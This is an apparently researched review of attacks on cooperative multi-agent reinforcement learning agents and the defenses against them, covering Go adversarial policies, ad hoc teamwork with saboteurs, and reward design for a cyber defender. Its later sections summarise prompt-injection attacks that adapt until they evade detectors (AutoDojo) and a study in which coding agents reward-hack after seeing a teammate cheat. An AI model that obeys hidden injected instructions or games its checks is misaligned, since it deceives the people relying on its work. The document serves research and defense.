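Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) show in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that attackers can disrupt cooperation with much less information than Fujimoto and Pedersen's attacker had. They tested two attacks on 22 tasks. Both attacks make small changes to what trained agents observe, to make the agents disagree about what is happening. For example, if several agents need to attack the weakest enemy together, the attacker only has to make each agent see a different enemy as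 the weakest.

The Misalign attack records what the agents observe and trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others', which is possible because the agents share an environment. It then searches for changes that make these predictions as wrong as possible. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations could be enough. On five of six StarCraft tasks, Misalign did more damage at many attack strengths than an attack that had learned to imitate the victims from their observations and actions.

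In the Hadamard attack, the attacker can't read the agents' observations but shifts them in perpendicular directions, such as (ε, ε) for one agent and (ε, −ε) for another. The attack consistently did more damage than random noise in a simulated warehouse and in a game about collecting food, but in three of the StarCraft tasks it often did little more than noise.

| Tested attack | What the attacker knows | What it changes | When |
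|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimoto and Pedersen | Network parameters | Public beliefs | During training |
| Zhou and Liu | Network parameters | Observations | After training |
| Li, Mao and colleagues | Recorded play, rewards and group averages | Actions of the agents it takes over | After training |
| Andam and colleagues, Misalign | Observations | Observations | After training |
| Andam and colleagues, Hadamard | Number of agents; size and limits of observations | Observations | After training |

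All of these attackers need some access to the system, even those that know very little about it. The attacker in Fujimoto's reward-free experiments could only play against its victim and watch.

The food-collecting game provides some evidence that cooperation itself is a weakness. Andam and colleagues used four versions in which every agent had to act at once to collect food, and four otherwise identical versions without this rule. At a strength of 0.2, Misalign lengthened the games more under the rule in all four pairs. In one pair the increase was 139% with the rule and 32% without it. At the highest strength, 0.75, it did so in three of the four pairs. But the rule changes the task, not how the agents learn, so the result doesn't show that methods for speeding up cooperation make agents more vulnerable.

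Research on communication comes closer to that claim, because it studies attacks on messages that agents send only to coordinate. Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication*, found that altered messages could severely reduce performance, although the effect weakened as the number of benign agents grew. Standen, Kim and Szabo, in *Finding the Weakest Link*, use gradients to identify the most susceptible messages, agent and moments.

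For public beliefs, the claim is true in the limited sense that an attacker has one more input to alter. It is unclear whether this leaves a group worse off, since the five methods without public beliefs never reached the optimal policy in Trade Comm, even without an attack. Testing this would require attacking those methods too, with equally large changes to the inputs they use, and comparing the rewards each method still earns.

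## Proposed defenses and ways of testing agents

At the end of the reward-free attack paper, Fujimoto and colleagues suggest three defenses: testing agents against such attackers before deployment, letting agents keep learning after deployment, and switching among several policies. They tested none of these, and they left better ways of detecting an attack to future research. Fujimoto is also one of three principal investigators on PNNL's project *Online Preemptive Threat Inference and Mitigation for Multi-Agent Autonomous Vehicle Systems*.

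### What each defense would change

The attack assumes that nobody has already found and fixed the victim's weakness. Developers could find and fix it first by using test opponents, which would be easy to build because they need so little access to the victim. But passing such a test would be weak evidence that the victim is safe. A developer who had tested the Breakthrough victim only against entropy attackers that could read its policy would have judged it safe, yet it lost almost every game to entropy attackers that learned from its recorded moves.

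If the victim kept learning, the assumption that its policy is fixed would no longer hold. The attacker's records of the victim's past play would become less useful as the victim changed. However, the developer would have to keep testing the agent, since the version in use would no longer be the one tested. The victim would also learn partly from games against its attacker, which might teach it bad habits.

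If the victim switched between policies, the attacker could no longer assume it was observing only one. Suppose a victim has two policies that choose different moves in some position, each with certainty, and it uses each policy in half of its games. The attacker would observe an even split between the moves and calculate an entropy of 0.69, although neither policy is uncertain. It would then seek positions where the policies disagree, which may not be where either is weak. But a victim that switches with fixed probabilities is still a fixed opponent, and an attacker could train against the mixture. Switching would therefore help most if the policies had different weaknesses.

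### Does training against attackers work?

Much of the evidence on defending and testing agents comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained attackers that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, though amateurs can beat the same attackers. The attack exploits KataGo's poor judgment of ring-shaped groups of stones, which it fails to protect from capture. The researchers also found that this weakness persisted after KataGo had trained against the attack.

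*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. Its attackers could query the victim's network on any position, which is more access than Fujimoto's reward-free attacker had. The first defense came from KataGo's developer, who had added ring-shaped positions to the program's training games. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But the team then trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8% as much computing power as the defense, and its win rate rose to 92%.

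For the second defense, the team alternated between training an attacker and training the victim to resist it, for nine rounds. The final victim could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the ninth attacker, trained against this final victim, won 42% of games even when the victim used 65,536 search steps per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the victim's computing power, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 search steps per move but only 4% when it used 4,096. The training therefore made the victim harder to beat, at least when it had time to search.

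The third defense replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The new program lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it, and 2.5% to the original attacker, which had never played it. Programs with different architectures can therefore share a weakness, which matters for Fujimoto's suggestion to switch among policies. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, which both kinds of program used to learn, so the different learning algorithms that Fujimoto's team recommends might work better.

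They also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the victim to resist them. They suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing power, or updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. The second suggestion is close to Fujimoto's idea of continued learning, but they did not test it either.

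Retraining also had limited success in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a zero-sum game, it protected a victim from a single attacker the defender already knew about, but the protection collapsed when the attackers retrained.

Results with language models are more encouraging. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), researchers trained a model together with an attacker that learned to write prompts to elicit harmful answers. They then tested the model against three established attacks that adapt to it. The success rates of the two attacks that write readable prompts fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. The success rate of the third, which does not aim for readable text, fell from 62% to 25%. This suggests that training against an attacker may help less when later attacks are unlike those in training.

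An attacker can adapt to a detector too. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Its attacker rewrites the instructions until they get past the defense, so it can adapt again after a detector is retrained. The strongest defenses in the tests restrict where an agent's tools can get their inputs instead of trying to recognize malicious text. A comparable defense for an agent on a power grid might be a hard limit on the voltages it can set, regardless of its policy's output.

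### Partners who may be hostile

Fujimoto's three suggested defenses all treat the attacker as an opponent. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, which he wrote with Samrat Chatterjee and Auroop Ganguly, considers an attacker that may look like a teammate. It is a position paper without experiments, and the ICML workshop listed it as a "Blue Sky Idea".

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with partners an agent has not met before. Fujimoto and colleagues give the examples of buildings or power plants that have to coordinate with unfamiliar agents from allied plants, and an automated car that has to respond to human drivers. Agents that have only trained with each other tend to do badly with new partners because they depend on their training partners. Research on ad hoc teamwork tries to fix this, but it usually assumes that everyone wants to cooperate. The three authors knew of only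 one earlier study that included an adversary.

Attacks are harder to recognize when an agent's partners are unknown, because it has no record of how they normally behave. An attacker might also secretly control an apparent ally. An agent has to trust some partners in order to cooperate, but trusting all of them makes it easy to exploit. Helping a partner that lacks skill may make sense, but helping a saboteur could make things worse.

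A calculation shows why hostile partners are hard to tell apart from weak ones. Suppose 5% of new partners are hostile and the rest are weak. Hostile partners fail at an important task 90% of the time, and weak ones fail 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a partner is hostile is only 14% after one failure, 32% after two in a row, and 59% after three. By then the group may have suffered serious damage, and a clever attacker could cooperate until a failure would do the most harm.

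Fujimoto and his co-authors argue that a formal model of the problem should specify the distribution of adversaries that may join the group, how diverse those adversaries are, and a reward function that accounts for their number and types. The 5% in the example comes from the distribution. Diversity determines whether a 90% failure rate is reasonable for every hostile partner, since some may sabotage the group only occasionally. The reward function would determine how sure an agent should be before it stops cooperating. The paper does not propose a formula for any of these.

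Evaluation would also have to change, because a team's average score with well-meaning partners is a poor measure of how it would cope with a saboteur. Fujimoto and his coauthors want researchers to define success for cases where some partners will probably try to subvert the group. In some of these cases, limiting the damage might be a more realistic goal than finishing the task.

Later research has filled only part of this gap. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) still described ad hoc teamwork as a field in which partners' goals never conflict, but *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) argued that an agent should not assume everyone it meets is a potential collaborator. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents against the worst-case mix of partners and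 found them more robust than agents trained by self-play. This method addresses uncertainty about the distribution of partners, but even the worst mix need not include anyone who wants the team to fail. *ROTATE* (2025) generated teammates that were challenging but largely competent.

The position paper also recommends building on adversarial training, in which an agent learns while an attacker tries to lower its reward. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) show why this often fails in cooperative games. The attacker can refuse to cooperate, and the victim learns nothing because no policy would help. Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow only attackers that would be an ideal partner for at least one possible teammate.

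Such attackers can help testers find an agent's weaknesses. In a game about cooking in a cramped kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself but only 4.6 when paired with one of these attackers. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the attacker went the other way, so they blocked each other.

In a game about collecting matching coins, agents trained with ordinary adversarial training scored zero against every attack. Agents trained against the restricted attackers scored 0.72 and 0.88 in two tests against such attackers. But every agent scored zero with a partner that refused to collect coins. When a task needs both partners, training can't protect an agent from a partner that won't take part, so the agent would have to recognize the saboteur and find another partner.

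Larger groups may be able to outvote a saboteur. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models ranked items by their usefulness for survival, and lost little accuracy when one member was told to sabotage the ranking. The teams' tendency to compromise, which also made them ignore experts, probably diluted the bad advice. This saboteur had no training, however, whereas the attackers in *Learning to Lie* had learned how to mislead their teams and did damage. Bad behavior can also spread without a hostile designer, which Fujimoto's attack experiments do not test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of coding agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

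### Crash tests for trained agents

In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) propose a way to test agents when conditions differ from those in training. They compare it to crash-testing cars. They track performance over many episodes because an agent that starts well and then deteriorates may have the same average score as one that stays steady.

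If the tester controls when conditions change, the method compares two runs of the same agent. Both use the same random seeds in a deterministic simulation, so they are identical until the change at time T. The effect of the change is then

E[X(t > T) | changed] − E[X(t > T) | unchanged],

where X(t) is the agent's performance in episode t. If the agent averages 12 after the change and would have averaged 20 without it, the effect is −8 per episode, or −400 over 50 episodes. This is convincing evidence of cause and effect, but it depends on being able to replay the same events exactly, which is impossible on a real power grid.

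If the tester can't control the timing, the team recommends forecasting the agent's performance over the next 100 episodes, with a range that should contain 99% of future results. By default, the forecast assumes that any trend gradually fades:

ŷ(t+h) = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) b,

where ℓ is the current level, b is the trend per episode, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent is at 10 and losing 0.5 per episode. With φ = 0.9, the forecast levels off at 5.5, but if the decline continued at the same rate, the agent would reach −40 after 100 episodes. The forecast could therefore be much too optimistic about an agent under a sustained attack.

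For single agents, the team altered the images in nine Atari games with the fast gradient sign method, which Fujimoto and Pedersen also used on public beliefs. They compared agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, over 100 games each, starting the attacks halfway through. Performance usually fell as the attacks grew stronger, and it fell clearly at strengths of 0.5 and above, which are very large changes on the usual 0-to-1 scale for pixel brightness.

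PPO generally lost at least as much as A2C under constant attack, so the team concluded that A2C was more robust. But when the attacks came at random, PPO usually had the higher forecast, although the ranges overlapped in every game except Pong. The difference may be partly because PPO scores higher in all of these games without an attack, so its score has further to fall. The proposed protocol ranks agents by how much they lose, which could favor an agent that did not score well even without an attack.

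The multi-agent test used PowerGridworld, a simulation in which five agents manage buildings and must together keep the voltage within limits. The team replaced one, two or three of the agents with ones from another group that had trained separately and achieved a similar score. Replacing one or two made little difference, but replacing three reduced performance sharply. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one reduced performance more than replacing three with trained outsiders. The test used only one outside group, and another might have fit in better or worse.

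Neither test includes an attacker like the ones in Fujimoto's earlier experiments. The changes in PowerGridworld come from other agents that aren't trying to do harm, while the hostile Atari attacks alter the images directly instead of coming from another player. The untrained agent does provide a comparison that the navigation experiment lacked, and it shows that one merely incompetent replacement can cause a large drop.

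### Designing rewards for a cyber defender

Fujimoto has also worked on training an agent to defend a computer network. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), Mukherjee, Chatterjee, Fujimoto and two colleagues asked whether a language model could help choose the defender's rewards. PNNL lists the paper among those accepted for the AAAI conference in January 2026.

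The defender protects a simulated network of 15 computers. At each step it can add a decoy computer, remove one or do nothing. In the baseline designed by human experts, the defender loses 20 points for adding a decoy. The team prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for a more "proactive" defender, and the first version it generated awarded 20 points for each decoy instead. After the team refined the prompt, a second version deducted 5 points for either adding a decoy or doing nothing, with small recurring penalties for both.

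The model also generated "aggressive" and "stealthy" versions of the attacker, which change only how heavily the attacker's actions count in the defender's rewards. For example, the final, damaging action counts for 50 points in the baseline, 150 in the aggressive version, and 15 in the stealthy version. In both new versions, it also counts for a recurring 50 points. The attacker follows the same script every time and doesn't learn.

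The team trained a defender for each of the nine combinations and tested it in 50 episodes of 100 steps. They scored each defender by how long it delayed the attacker's first damaging action, and the score was the number of steps that this delay exceeded in 95% of episodes.

| Defender's rewards | Baseline attacker | Stealthy attacker | Aggressive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 steps | 13 steps | 10 steps |
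| Proactive, version 1 | 11 steps | 13 steps | 12 steps |
| Proactive, version 2 | 11 steps | 18 steps | 15 steps |

The expert-designed defender did best against the baseline attacker, and the second proactive version did best against the other two attackers. The first proactive version placed far more decoys against the baseline attacker than the other defenders did, but did not delay it any longer. This may be because it received rewards for placing decoys whether or not they slowed the attacker.

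Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should switch policies according to the kind of attacker it meets. This resembles Fujimoto's earlier suggestion of using several policies, but they did not test a defender that switches. A defender also could not tell these attackers apart by watching them, because they all behave the same way. A simpler interpretation is that the team tried nine sets of rewards against one attacker, and the best set increased the delay from 15 steps to 18. Even that difference is uncertain, because each number comes from 50 episodes and depends on the two or three in which the attacker succeeded fastest. Mukherjee and colleagues name an attacker that learns as a next step, which would be needed to test whether the defender can withstand an opponent that adapts to it.
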